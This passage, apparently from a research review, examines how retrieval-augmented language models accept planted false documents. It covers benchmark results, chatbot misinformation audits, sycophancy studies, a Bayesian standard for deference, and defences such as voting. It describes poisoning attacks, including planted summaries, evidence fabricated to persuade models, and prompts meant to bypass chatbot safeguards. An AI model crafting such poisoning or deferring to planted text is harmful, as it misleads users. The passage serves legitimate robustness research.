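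Almost all the errors were the planted answer. In the GPT-5.4 run that the researchers analysed further, the agent solved 81 tasks without the summary. With it, the agent gave 12 correct answers, 87 planted ones and one other response. Some tasks have yes-or-no answers, where any wrong answer is the planted one, but excluding them does not lower the rate of conditional deference. The accuracy of a second agent program, MiroFlow, which also used GPT-5.4, fell from 70% to 22%, so the search program did not cause the whole effect.

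False passages filled the context in the earlier attack, but not here. GPT-5.4 made an average of 4.5 searches in the noisy condition, enough to return about 22 documents, counting repeats. At least one true record appeared in every run. The agent still accepted one document's claim over the others, so either it stopped searching before it had enough records to reject the claim, or it failed to use the records it had.

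### Stopping before the evidence is in

The researchers describe these two failures with a simple model. After each search, the agent either stops and answers or searches again. Let r be the probability that it has seen enough to refute the false claim before it stops. The probability d that it gives the planted answer is

d = (1 − r) · δ₀ + r · δ₁

where δ₀ is the probability of the planted answer if the agent has not seen a refutation, and δ₁ is the same probability if it has. More searching raises r, and better use of the evidence lowers δ₁.

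Suppose a refutation takes m steps, such as finding a supplier's code, then its shipments, then their arrival times. Before each search, the agent stops with probability s. If it goes on, the search completes the next step with probability p. With no limit on the number of searches, the chance of completing every step is

r = [(1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p)]ᵐ

With three steps, a 30% chance of stopping each time, and searches that always succeed, r is 0.7³, or about 34%. An agent that gives the planted answer whenever it stops early would therefore give it 66% of the time, even if it never made a mistake after seeing the refutation. If each search succeeded only half the time, that figure would rise to 84%. Without the false summary, the same agent could score 100%, because the summary is what leads it to stop early. A larger search budget would not help, because the agent stops before using up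 the one it has.

This worst case shows how perfect performance in the clean condition can coexist with frequent errors. The researchers did not estimate s, p or m for any real agent, but their search records fit the general idea. When the false summary was present, GPT-5.4's average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the number of tasks for which it retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45 to 16. The agent did not always need a complete set, though, since it solved 81 tasks in the clean condition with only 45 complete sets.

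Early stopping does not explain every failure. GPT-5.4 switched from the right answer to the planted one on 68 tasks, and on 10 of those it had retrieved a complete set of records. The researchers also examined three failed runs. In one, the agent stopped after two searches, before it could have known the answer. In another, it chose a branch after seeing that the battery there was under maintenance, although the question required a working one. In the third, it searched nine times, four more than in the clean condition, and twice saw a record of a late delivery by the supplier it chose. The researchers picked these runs to illustrate different failures, so the runs can't be used to estimate how common each failure is.

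### A direct falsehood against an indirect truth

The false summary states its answer in a sentence, while the agent has to work out the true answer from several records. Accuracy could therefore have fallen because the agent tends to choose direct statements, or answers that take less work, rather than because it is especially prone to accept false claims. The researchers tested this and several other explanations with GPT-5.4. Every row in the table includes the false claim.

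| Condition | Correct answers out of 100 | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 12 | 84.0% |
| General instruction to verify the answer | 28 | 69.1% |
| Warning about summaries, with advice to check the records | 67 | 19.8% |
| Requirement to cite at least two records | 64 | 21.0% |
| False claim in an anonymous forum post | 35 | 54.3% |
| False claim in an official audit report | 12 | 82.7% |
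| One set of records replaced by a direct true report | 63 | 35.8% |
| All the records placed in the prompt | 91 | 8.0% |

The direct true report raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 63, compared with 81 in the clean condition. Much of the original loss therefore came from the difference in directness. The exact share is unclear because the researchers did not test the direct true report without the false summary. GPT-5.4 would probably have solved more than 81 tasks in that condition, since it could have read the answer in the report. If it had solved all 100, the false summary would have lowered the score by 37 points, even alongside an equally direct true report.

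In the remaining failures, 29 of the 81 tasks it had solved before, GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer even though a direct report and a full set of records both supported the true one. A reversed test, in which the truth is stated directly and the falsehood must be inferred from several records, would show whether directness alone can also lead a model to the true answer.

When the researchers put all the records in the prompt, GPT-5.4 answered 91 tasks correctly despite the false summary. It got only nine wrong, so it must have correctly answered at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which it had switched answers. The model could evidently do the reasoning. But providing all the evidence also removed the need to search, so this test does not distinguish early stopping from other problems with handling search results.

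The prompt tests support the same conclusion. A general instruction to verify the answer and keep searching helped a little. The two instructions that worked much better told the agent that a document might state the answer directly and that it should prefer the underlying records. These instructions describe the planted document rather closely, so an operator who does not know what kind of falsehood to expect could not rely on a gain this large. The researchers present these two as tests of what the model can recover rather than as fair defences.

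*DRNoise* also makes trusting summaries look worse than it would be in ordinary work, because in its noisy condition every summary that answers the question is false. In a company where nearly all summaries are right, an agent that accepts them would save time and seldom go wrong. The benchmark measures what happens when summaries are false, and the harm from trusting them depends on how often they are. The paper includes no human baseline to show how many people would have checked the summaries.

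Shah and Ozgur (2026) included people in a similar test in *Synthetic Web*. They built four collections of fictional web articles, 15,476 articles in total, and forced one false article to the top of the agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, though this was a small sample from one of the four collections.

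GPT-5 used its search and reading tools about as often with the false article as without it (6.6 times versus 6.5), so a model can be misled without cutting its search short. The test shares the confound in *DRNoise*, because no single true article contained the full answer. The researchers also chose the false article's rank instead of letting the search engine decide, so the test doesn't cover the step that amplification measures. Shah and Ozgur designed 43% of the websites to be unreliable and included false claims in the ordinary collection, so the paper is wrong to describe the article as one falsehood among thousands of truthful sources.

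### Evidence from live search

Nobody can count all the false pages on the web, so researchers cannot calculate how much a live search engine amplifies them. Audits of chatbots provide less direct evidence, because they record whether an answer repeats a known falsehood but usually not which pages the chatbot retrieved. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly audits chatbots. Its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025.

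During that year, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers gave chatbots access to the web and had them answer more prompts instead of declining. The second change accounts for part of the increase. A NewsGuard passage quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that chatbots declined 31% of prompts in 2024 and none in 2025. If all other responses either repeated the false claim or debunked it, the share that debunked it rose from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts that chatbots answered, the share of responses repeating the claim rose from about 26% to 35%, a much smaller change than the rise from 18% to 35% across all prompts.

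The prompts also make the rate hard to apply to ordinary use. Dataconomy's *ai chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) describes ten false claims, each presented in three ways: neutrally, as if it were true, and in a form meant to bypass the chatbot's safeguards. A leading prompt can produce an error without any false page, as the differently worded health questions showed. Each chatbot apparently received only 30 prompts, so the rates The Decoder reported, 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, correspond to three and five responses.

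Perplexity, a search-based answer service, debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. It already retrieved web pages in 2024, so gaining web access cannot explain the decline. The pages it found may have changed, or the way it used them, but the audit cannot show which.

Sparse coverage of the topics plausibly explains many of these failures. When someone invents a story, the first pages about it are often the ones that spread it, since other people have no reason to write about an event that did not happen. For example, NewsGuard tested the claim that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Until journalists or fact-checkers respond, a search for such a claim may find only pages that repeat it. R is then barely larger than m, so nearly all the relevant context is false even if the retriever does not favor false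 passages.

This account fits an earlier audit, *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024), which reported that chatbots repeated invented stories from a network of fake local news sites in a third of their responses, and cited those sites as authorities. By contrast, annotators for *DRAGged into Conflicts* found misinformation in ordinary search results for only 5 of 458 queries. The two kinds of question probably differ greatly in how many reliable pages address them, though neither study measured this.

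Evidence from other languages is less clear. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, higher than in English. Those languages may have fewer reliable pages refuting a given claim, but they may also have more propaganda, and the audit counted refusals as failures. To test whether a lack of reliable pages is the cause, auditors would have to save the pages each chatbot retrieved and repeat the prompts after corrections appeared. If it is, errors should fall as true pages enter the results, much as GPT-5.4 improved when given a direct true report in *DRNoise*.

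Sparse coverage also does not explain the differences between products. In August 2025, Claude repeated a tenth of the claims and Perplexity repeated almost half of the same claims, although both could draw on much the same web. The products may differ in their search indexes, but also in how they select sources and how readily they repeat a claim that only weak sources support.

More recent results are mixed. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026, down from 35% in August 2025. However, the audit used only ten claims and a slightly different group of chatbots, so the drop may not reflect progress. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test its reporters developed with NewsGuard, with 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly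 well, but some of the AI summaries above search results warranted more caution. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so some had circulated for months and fact-checkers may already have answered them.

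## Why models defer to retrieved text

A false passage can spoil an answer only if the model accepts it. Models often accept false passages, even when they would have answered correctly without them. Researchers sometimes call this sycophancy, but in work on retrieval the word can also refer to how a model treats its user or how a retriever chooses passages.

### Deference to users, premises and passages

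Sycophancy usually means deference to the user. For example, a model that would otherwise have answered 86 billion might agree with a user who says they believe the brain has 97 billion neurons. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, set three conditions for calling a response sycophantic. The user must express a belief, preference or assumption, the response must move towards it, and the move must make the response less sound, for example because the model leaves out a correction. By this definition, a model is not sycophantic if it changes its answer because the user has supplied good evidence, since the change does not make the response less sound. Copying a planted passage after a neutral question is not sycophantic either, however wrong the answer, because the user has not expressed a view for the model to defer to.

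*FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025) uses the term "retrieval sycophancy" for a search that returns text agreeing with the premise of the question. If someone asks about the health benefits of eating glass, a retriever that looks for similar text may return satire or debunked myths, because those pages contain the same words. This raises the share of false passages among those that offer an answer, before the model reads anything.

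The proposed remedy is to search for evidence against the model's first answer. GPT-4o drafts an answer from the retrieved passages, then writes new queries to refute it. A separate classifier estimates the probability that each new passage contradicts the draft. If any estimate reaches 0.5, GPT-4o rewrites the answer using both sets of passages. On the 817 TruthfulQA questions, this system was about 80% accurate with either of two fixed collections of web text. Ravishankara also prompted the same model to imitate two earlier self-checking methods, Self-RAG and CRAG, and these imitations scored between 71% and 74%.

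The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak evidence that the retriever was biased. Ravishankara did not measure how often the retriever favoured a question's premise, and the comparison includes no ordinary RAG system. One of the two collections contained more counter-evidence than the other, yet the system answered only two more questions correctly with it. Some of the improvement may come from the rewriting prompt, which told GPT-4o to answer conservatively when the evidence was insufficient. This suits TruthfulQA, where many questions invite a popular myth as the answer. A direct test of the retriever would pose each question with and without its false premise and compare the shares of gold and false passages it retrieves.

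Retrieval-induced sycophancy is a fault of the language model, and it can occur even when the question is neutral and the search is unbiased. *DRNoise* distinguishes this failure from sycophancy. The conditions proposed by Li and colleagues support that distinction, because the model cannot be agreeing with the user if the user has expressed no opinion.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models revise their answers in response to information in the prompt, whoever supplies it. They call this in-context updating and consider it generally useful. They see sycophancy towards users as one way it fails, in which the model gives too much weight to a user's unsupported claim.

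The disagreement matters for training. If models defer to users mainly because doing so wins approval, training them not to flatter would do little to stop them from deferring to false passages. If deference to users and deference to retrieved text come from the same process, changing one will probably affect the other.

Assistants with long-term memory store what a user once said and retrieve it for a later question, so a memory can be both a user's belief and a retrieved text. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed a mistaken memory before factual questions, such as a user's recollection of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that matched the misleading memory rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. This result is consistent with deference to the user or to retrieved text.

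### One claim from many sources

Shapira and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly and then added one sentence endorsing a wrong option. They chose the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, ranked as most plausible, to make the suggestion tempting. They kept the claim the same but varied its source, attributing it to the user, an acquaintance, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources that agreed, or a lookup tool that the model called itself.

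The models followed false claims from every type of source. Credible outside sources persuaded them far more often than the user's belief did, though the user had more influence than an acquaintance with no credentials. Results from a lookup tool were particularly persuasive. The user merely reporting the tool's result persuaded most models nearly as much, which suggests that the apparent quality of the evidence mattered more than how it reached the prompt.

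In another test, the researchers described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models adopted its answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. They also had the user and a source endorse different wrong options in the same prompt. When a model changed its answer, it more often switched to the option endorsed by whichever of the two the prompt presented as more trustworthy.

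A model could still be trying to please the user, who normally reads the answer. To test this, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. Comprehension questions and a side task indicated that the models distinguished the two cases. In the side task, they earned points by choosing one option if the user would see the response and another if not.

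This is good evidence that the models were not adapting their answers to the audience. Approval may still have helped create the habit, since a model could learn to agree with people during training and continue to do so without an audience. Both versions of the prompt also specified that only factual correctness counted, which may have weakened any tendency to please.

The experiment used one-sentence claims, and the prompts asked only for the letter of an option. Retrieved passages usually contain details and arguments, and they seldom state how often their author is right. The results therefore suggest a general tendency to defer to whatever looks like evidence, but they do not measure how strongly these models would defer to a false document.

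### The user against the database

Older models seemed to rely more on text from the user than on text from the database. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, tested six models, including ChatGPT-3.5, Mistral and two sizes of Llama 2, on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset built from Wikipedia articles. For each question, they took a passage with the correct answer and made a second version with a wrong one. A language model reworded one of the two so they would not be near copies. One version went into the prompt as part of the user's message and the other as text from the database.

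The models were more likely to give a wrong answer when the false version came from the user, in extreme cases three times as likely. A smaller test with Llama 3 8B found the same bias. The researchers call it authority bias and distinguish it from sycophancy because the user in these prompts supplies information without expressing a preference for any answer.

Position is another possible explanation. In the paper's illustration, the user's text comes before the question and the database text comes after it, so the preference for the user could partly be a preference for text that comes before the question. Putting both passages in the same place and changing only their labels would separate the effect of source from that of position.

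The database passages in this experiment had no credentials, which may explain why the preference for users seems to conflict with the results for the newer models. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, users also had more influence than a source without credentials, but less than sources described as experts or reference works. A retrieved web page falls between these cases, since its title or address may suggest authority without proving it. In *DRNoise*, an official audit report likewise had more influence than an anonymous forum post.

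### What a stubborn model misses

Making models harder to persuade might also make them reject correct suggestions. Shapira and colleagues examined this by adding questions that a model had at first answered wrongly and having the user or a credible source endorse the right option, so that half of all suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and the credible source's in 27%, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5.

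These rates combine correct and false suggestions, so they are not rates of sycophancy, but they do limit how often each model can have adopted each kind. Sonnet 5's overall rate of 98% for credible sources means that it adopted at least 96% of their false suggestions. It must also have adopted at least 56% of the user's false suggestions. Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the credible sources' correct suggestions, so when it was wrong and a credible source gave it the right answer, it stayed wrong at least 46% of the time.

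On a set like this, a model that accepts every suggestion and one that rejects every suggestion would both answer half the questions correctly. Sonnet 5's tendency to change its answers would probably suit a company whose documents are nearly all accurate and current, while Opus 5's tendency to keep them would be more useful where someone is planting false text.

Differences between models could reflect how sure each one was of its first answer. The researchers therefore changed the behaviour of individual models, using prompts that warned against agreeing with the user and, for two open models, a method that adjusts the model's internal activity. These measures made the models less likely to adopt the source's suggestions as well as the user's, even though the prompts mentioned only the user. The two reductions were correlated at 0.87 for the four frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

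### Inside the model

One proposed mechanism is attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Zhang and colleagues report in *Magic Mushroom* that noisy documents shift the model's attention, which lowers the quality of its answers. This is plausible because attention weights add up to 1, so tokens in a new passage can gain weight only if others lose it. However, a shift in attention may accompany an error without causing it. To establish a cause, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes.

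Shapira and colleagues did this with two open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples for each model in which it had given in to a user's unsupported suggestion or doubt. They then estimated how much each of the model's weights, or parameters, contributed to those responses. If ℓ is a measure of how unlikely the model finds a response, setting the weight w to zero changes ℓ by approximately

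−w · ∂ℓ/∂w

Removing a weight with a large positive score should make the sycophantic response less likely. The researchers kept the weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero.

On new questions with the same kinds of user pressure, the rate of giving in fell from 57.4% to 37.5% for Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% for Qwen. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. The models mostly kept their general abilities, though Qwen's score on MMLU, another multi-subject test, dropped from 67.9% to 64.3%.

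Removing the weights also made the models less responsive to reliable sources, even though none of the examples used to choose those weights involved an outside source. The table shows how far a claim moved each model towards the endorsed answer, measured in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of that answer.

| Claim added to the prompt | Llama, original | Llama, weights removed | Qwen, original | Qwen, weights removed |
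|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| User endorses the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

A shift of 6.14 multiplies the odds of the endorsed answer by about 460, while a shift of 2.86 multiplies them by about 17. Removing the weights reduced both useful and harmful shifts in both models. In Llama, useful corrections from a reliable source lost more of their shift (53%) than harmful ones did (40%). The result was better in Qwen, which lost 25% of the useful shift and 36% of the harmful one.

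The researchers also repeated the selection of weights using only examples in which a model had followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before, compared with 70% to 85% for two selections based on different samples of user pressure. Deference to users and deference to sources therefore seem to depend partly on the same weights and partly on different ones. This supports grouping the two together, which *DRNoise* avoids, at least for these small models, but it leaves room for treating them separately. The method did not consistently reduce other behaviour that people call sycophancy, such as excessive praise for a user's work.

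### When deference is reasonable

We can call deference excessive only if we have a standard for the right amount. Shapira and colleagues suggest Bayes' rule, which gives the confidence a reader should have after seeing new evidence. They do not claim that language models follow it. In practice nobody knows exactly how reliable a passage is, but an example with assumed numbers shows which features of a mixture should matter.

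Suppose a question has two possible answers and a reader is 90% sure of the true one, which is odds of 9 to 1. Each passage supports one of the answers, and each is independently right 80% of the time. A passage is then four times as likely to support an answer if that answer is true as if it is false. Every gold passage multiplies the odds of the truth by 4, and every false passage divides them by 4. With G gold and M false passages,

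odds of the true answer = 9 × 4^(G − M)

and the reader's confidence is the odds divided by the odds plus 1.

| Gold passages | False passages | False share of answer-bearing passages | Confidence in the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 90% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 36% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 | 12% |
| 10 | 12 | 0.55 | 36% |

A reader who starts out 90% confident in the correct answer should keep it after seeing two false passages and one gold passage, which lower that confidence to 69%. Four false passages and two gold ones lower it to 36%, so the reader should switch, even though the ratio is the same. The decision depends on how many more false passages there are than gold ones, and a surplus of two is enough to change it even when the passages are almost evenly divided.

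Some overrides are therefore reasonable. A model that gave the false answer after reading four false passages and two gold ones could have weighed the evidence correctly, yet the experimenter would still count the response as an override. Most ratio sweeps also cannot show whether the ratio of false to gold passages or the surplus of false ones affects the model's answer, because both rise together when the number of answer-bearing passages stays fixed. An experimenter could separate them by comparing one gold and two false passages with two gold and four false, which doubles the surplus but keeps the ratio the same.

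These calculations depend heavily on the passages being independent. An exact copy adds no evidence, because it would contain the same text whether or not the original was right. The next table keeps four false passages and two gold ones but changes where they came from.

| Origin of the six passages | Independent gold sources | Independent false sources | Confidence in the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
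| All independent | 2 | 4 | 36% |
| The false passages copy one text | 2 | 1 | 97% |
| Each side copies one text | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Only the gold passages copy one text | 1 | 4 | 12% |

The model's prompt could look almost the same in all four rows, yet the justified confidence ranges from 12% to 97%. A reader often suspects copying but can't confirm it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a second false passage copied the first. If the reader's answer is correct, the chance that the second passage agrees with the first is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the passages' answer is correct instead, the chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The second passage therefore divides the odds on the reader's answer by only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, whereas an independent passage would divide them by 4. A model that follows the majority without accounting for where the passages came from will give repeated text too much weight.

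With more than two possible answers, agreement between independent passages becomes stronger evidence, because separate mistakes would rarely produce the same wrong answer. Suppose there are ten equally likely wrong answers, the reader is still 90% sure of the truth beforehand, and each passage is still right 80% of the time. Two false passages that agree, against one gold passage, again leave the reader 69% confident in the truth, but four against two now leave only 5%. Someone who plants several texts with the same false number exploits this inference, which would be sound if the texts were independent.

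The 80% figure is also an assumption. If passages on a topic are right only half the time, a passage supporting one of two answers should leave the reader's odds unchanged. If most of the text on the topic is planted, a passage's support for an answer should make the reader doubt that answer.

The same rule helps to interpret the stated-accuracy tests. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of one of ten options, and a source whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options endorses a different one. If the source is right 90% of the time, the reader should consider the two options equally likely, so switching would not be a serious failure. If it is right 20% of the time, the reader should still favour the original answer by 36 to 1.

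### Prior knowledge and plausible errors

By this standard, the surer a model is of its answer, the more firmly it should keep it. When there are two possible answers and one passage contradicts the model's, the model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the passage's reliability. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested how closely that year's models met this standard. They had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions from drug information pages, news, sports records and Wikipedia, and recorded each model's answer without a document. They then supplied the document, with either the correct answer or an altered one.

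| Model | Followed a false document when its own answer was right | Followed a correct document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |

The paper also reports a "context bias" of 15.7% for Claude Opus. This is half the 31.3% in the table because it is an average over both groups of questions.

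Claude Opus accepted correct documents as often as GPT-4o did, but accepted false ones only about half as often. This is evidence against a fixed trade-off between resisting falsehoods and accepting corrections. Shapira and colleagues may have found a tighter link between the two because they chose the most tempting wrong option for every question. Many of the false documents in *ClashEval* contained absurd values, which a model with good general knowledge could reject without also rejecting accurate documents.

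Wu and colleagues varied the plausibility of answers in the retrieved text by multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving dates by up to 100 years, and replacing names with similar, invented or comical ones. In general, the further the altered answer was from the original, the less often the models adopted it. For one question, GPT-4o accepted a change of a man's birthplace from Simferopol to Sevastopol but rejected "Simpsonsopolis".

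Some of this resistance may have come from clues in the altered text. Without a document, GPT-4o gave that man's birthplace as Kharkiv. With a document that gave it as "Simpsonsopolis", the model answered Simferopol, so it had evidently inferred the right name from the joke. At least one reference answer is also faulty as printed. It lists the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of about 200 metres per second.

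The models' confidence also mattered, but less than the Bayesian standard would suggest. The researchers measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its answer when it had no document. For every 10-point increase in this probability, the models' preference for the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. An ideal reader who knew how reliable the documents were would switch sharply from following them to ignoring them once its confidence passed a certain level. But token probabilities are only a rough guide to how often a model is right, and the documents varied in plausibility, so even a careful reader's preference would have changed more gradually.

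The wording of the prompt also affected how much the models deferred to the document. The standard prompt told them to use the retrieved context to answer. A stricter one forbade them to rely on previous knowledge, and a looser one let them use reasonable judgement based on what they knew. With the looser prompt, GPT-4 preferred the document less, and its preference fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose. Models therefore defer partly because they are told to, and an experiment that tells a model to answer only from the context produces some of the deference it measures.

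Surrounding text can weaken a false document's influence. When Wu and colleagues added four other documents on similar topics, GPT-4o followed the false one on 38.3% of the questions it had answered correctly without documents, down from 58.2%. Its accuracy with a correct document fell only from 94.1% to 92.2%. If the added documents contained no answer, they lowered the misinformation ratio from 1 to 0.2 but left the false share of answer-bearing passages at 1. With the extra documents, Claude Opus followed the false one only 5 percentage points less often, and its accuracy with a correct document fell by nearly 10 points.

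Carefully fabricated evidence can make falsehoods plausible to newer models too. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to turn news articles into three kinds of false claims, from overt falsehoods to subtle distortions, and to invent evidence for each. In further rounds, GPT-4.1 checked the evidence for conflicts with well-known facts and rewrote it to remove them. Seven models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

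GPT-5's average rating for the subtle distortions rose from 1.94 without evidence to 3.57 after one round of work on the evidence and 3.91 after three. Evidence made by an earlier, cruder method lowered the rating slightly, from 1.94 to 1.72, so the ratings evidently depended on the quality of the evidence. The final rating was 2.86 for overt falsehoods, which the model could more easily check against what it had learned in training, and 2.34 for those about health.

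The paper's headline figure, an average 93% increase in belief, is less informative than these ratings because the scale starts at 1. GPT-5's rating rose by 140% for overt falsehoods and 102% for subtle ones, yet its final rating for the overt ones was still on the disbelieving side of the scale. The paper also suggests that reasoning models are more susceptible. However, Qwen-turbo, the model it classes as a reasoning model, ended with a rating of 4.05 for subtle falsehoods, about the same as the 4.07 for GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model without built-in reasoning.

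Human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, so a person without other sources might well have been persuaded too. A reader who cannot check such evidence should become somewhat more inclined to believe the claim. How much more depends on how often evidence of that quality is false, and in this experiment it was always false.

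## What defences achieve at each ratio

A defence that helps when most passages are false may hurt when most are gold, so a score at one ratio is a poor measure of its overall value. Zhang and colleagues tested four defences on the single-hop questions of *Magic Mushroom* at noise ratios from 0 to 100%. The table gives the scores of Llama-3.1 8B, out of 100, with ten documents in the prompt. About a third of the noise is false. Without retrieval, the model scored 36.8.

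| Noise ratio | Plain RAG | SKR | DRAGIN | CRAG | Chain-of-Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.1 | 41.5 | 57.0 | 70.9 | 87.1 |
| 50% | 73.9 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 65.4 | 74.9 |
| 70% | 59.9 | 38.0 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 63.7 |
| 90% | 44.9 | 38.4 | 41.4 | 37.3 | 45.2 |
| 100% | 18.0 | 36.7 | 30.9 | 21.7 | 14.5 |

### When a flat curve means ignored evidence

SKR prompts the model to judge whether it needs more information to answer the question, and uses retrieval only if the answer is yes. Its score fell by less than 5 points between clean documents and pure noise, while plain RAG's fell by 66. SKR probably lost so little because the model answered most questions without reading any documents. Its scores stayed close to 36.8, the model's score without retrieval, and clean documents raised that score by only 5 points under SKR, compared with 47 under plain RAG.

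Zhang and colleagues suggest that SKR and DRAGIN assess how useful documents are and reject some good ones along with the noise. This can't be right for SKR, because the prompt printed in the paper contains only the question, so the model makes its choice without seeing the documents.

A simple comparison shows how little that choice achieves. Suppose a system ignored its documents on a randomly chosen share s of the questions and used plain RAG on the rest. Its expected score would be

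s × 36.8 + (1 − s) × plain RAG score

As the model writes, DRAGIN uses the model's confidence to decide whether to retrieve. DRAGIN's clean score of 57.0 corresponds to an s of 57%. With that share, the random system would score 52.6, 46.7, 40.3 and 28.8 in the remaining rows of the table, and DRAGIN scores only 0.5 to 2.6 points higher. SKR corresponds to an s of 90% and stays within 2 points of the random system at each ratio in the table. For this model, neither method was much better than chance at choosing when to use the documents.

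SKR starts to outperform plain RAG at a noise ratio of about 93%, as does using no retrieval at all. If every question came with either ten gold documents or ten noise documents, SKR would be the better choice only if more than about 70% of the questions came with noise. With a stronger model, SKR loses less on clean documents relative to what it gains on noise. Llama-3.1 70B with SKR scored 62.7 on clean documents and 49.4 on pure noise, compared with 81.9 and 28.9 for plain RAG.

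### Notes and relevance checks

Chain-of-Note has the model summarise the documents and discuss their relevance before it answers. If no document is relevant, the model answers without them. With Llama-3.1 8B, this raised the score by up to 4 points at noise ratios below 100%, but lowered it by 3.5 points when all the documents were noise. Checking relevance doesn't by itself identify false documents, because a document whose correct answer has been swapped for a false one is as relevant as the original.

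Chain-of-Note's effect varied between models. At a noise ratio of 90%, it raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 57.9 to 72.4 but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 61.9 to 53.8. Most of DeepSeek-R1's gain came from answering more often, since its abstention rate fell from 26.6% to 11.4%. If abstentions scored zero, the average score of the answers it gave rose only from about 79 to 82.

CRAG checks the retrieved documents before the model answers, then refines them or, in some versions, searches the web for more. It lowered Llama-3.1 8B's score by 13 points on clean documents and raised it by less than 4 on pure noise. Across the models tested on pure noise, CRAG scored slightly lower than plain RAG for five of eight, while Chain-of-Note scored higher than plain RAG for seven of ten. These results contradict the paper's claim that every defence except Chain-of-Note clearly beat plain RAG on pure noise.

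An operator also can't choose a defence from the noise ratio alone. Two of the paper's fixed scenarios contain three gold documents out of ten. CRAG raised Llama-3.1 8B's score from 46.8 to 54.8 in the one with three false documents, but lowered it from 75.2 to 65.1 in the one with a single false document. Chain-of-Note did worst with two gold and four false documents, where it lowered the score from 47.5 to 35.9.

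### Answering from each passage and counting

In a voting defence, the model answers the question once for each passage, using only that passage, or replies that it doesn't know. The system then returns the answer with the most votes. A false passage can add one vote, but it cannot affect how the model reads the other passages.

This makes it possible to calculate how many bad passages the result can withstand. Let a be the number of votes for the leading answer and b the number for the runner-up. Replacing one passage can take a vote from the leader and give one to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two. If k′ passages may be replaced, the leading answer is safe when

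a − b > 2k′

With votes of 7 to 1, the margin is 6. Two replacements can at worst make the vote 5 to 3, so the answer stays the same. Three can make it 4 to 4, so the answer is no longer guaranteed. The next table applies the rule to ten passages, assuming that distractors add no votes unless they mislead the model.

| Votes for the true answer | Votes for one false answer | No vote | Margin | Replacements the true answer is certain to survive |
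|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | −1 | The false answer already leads |

Distractors thus weaken the guarantee even when they don't mislead the model, because they take places that could have gone to passages with votes for the correct answer. A near miss that misleads the model does more damage, since it adds a vote for a wrong answer.

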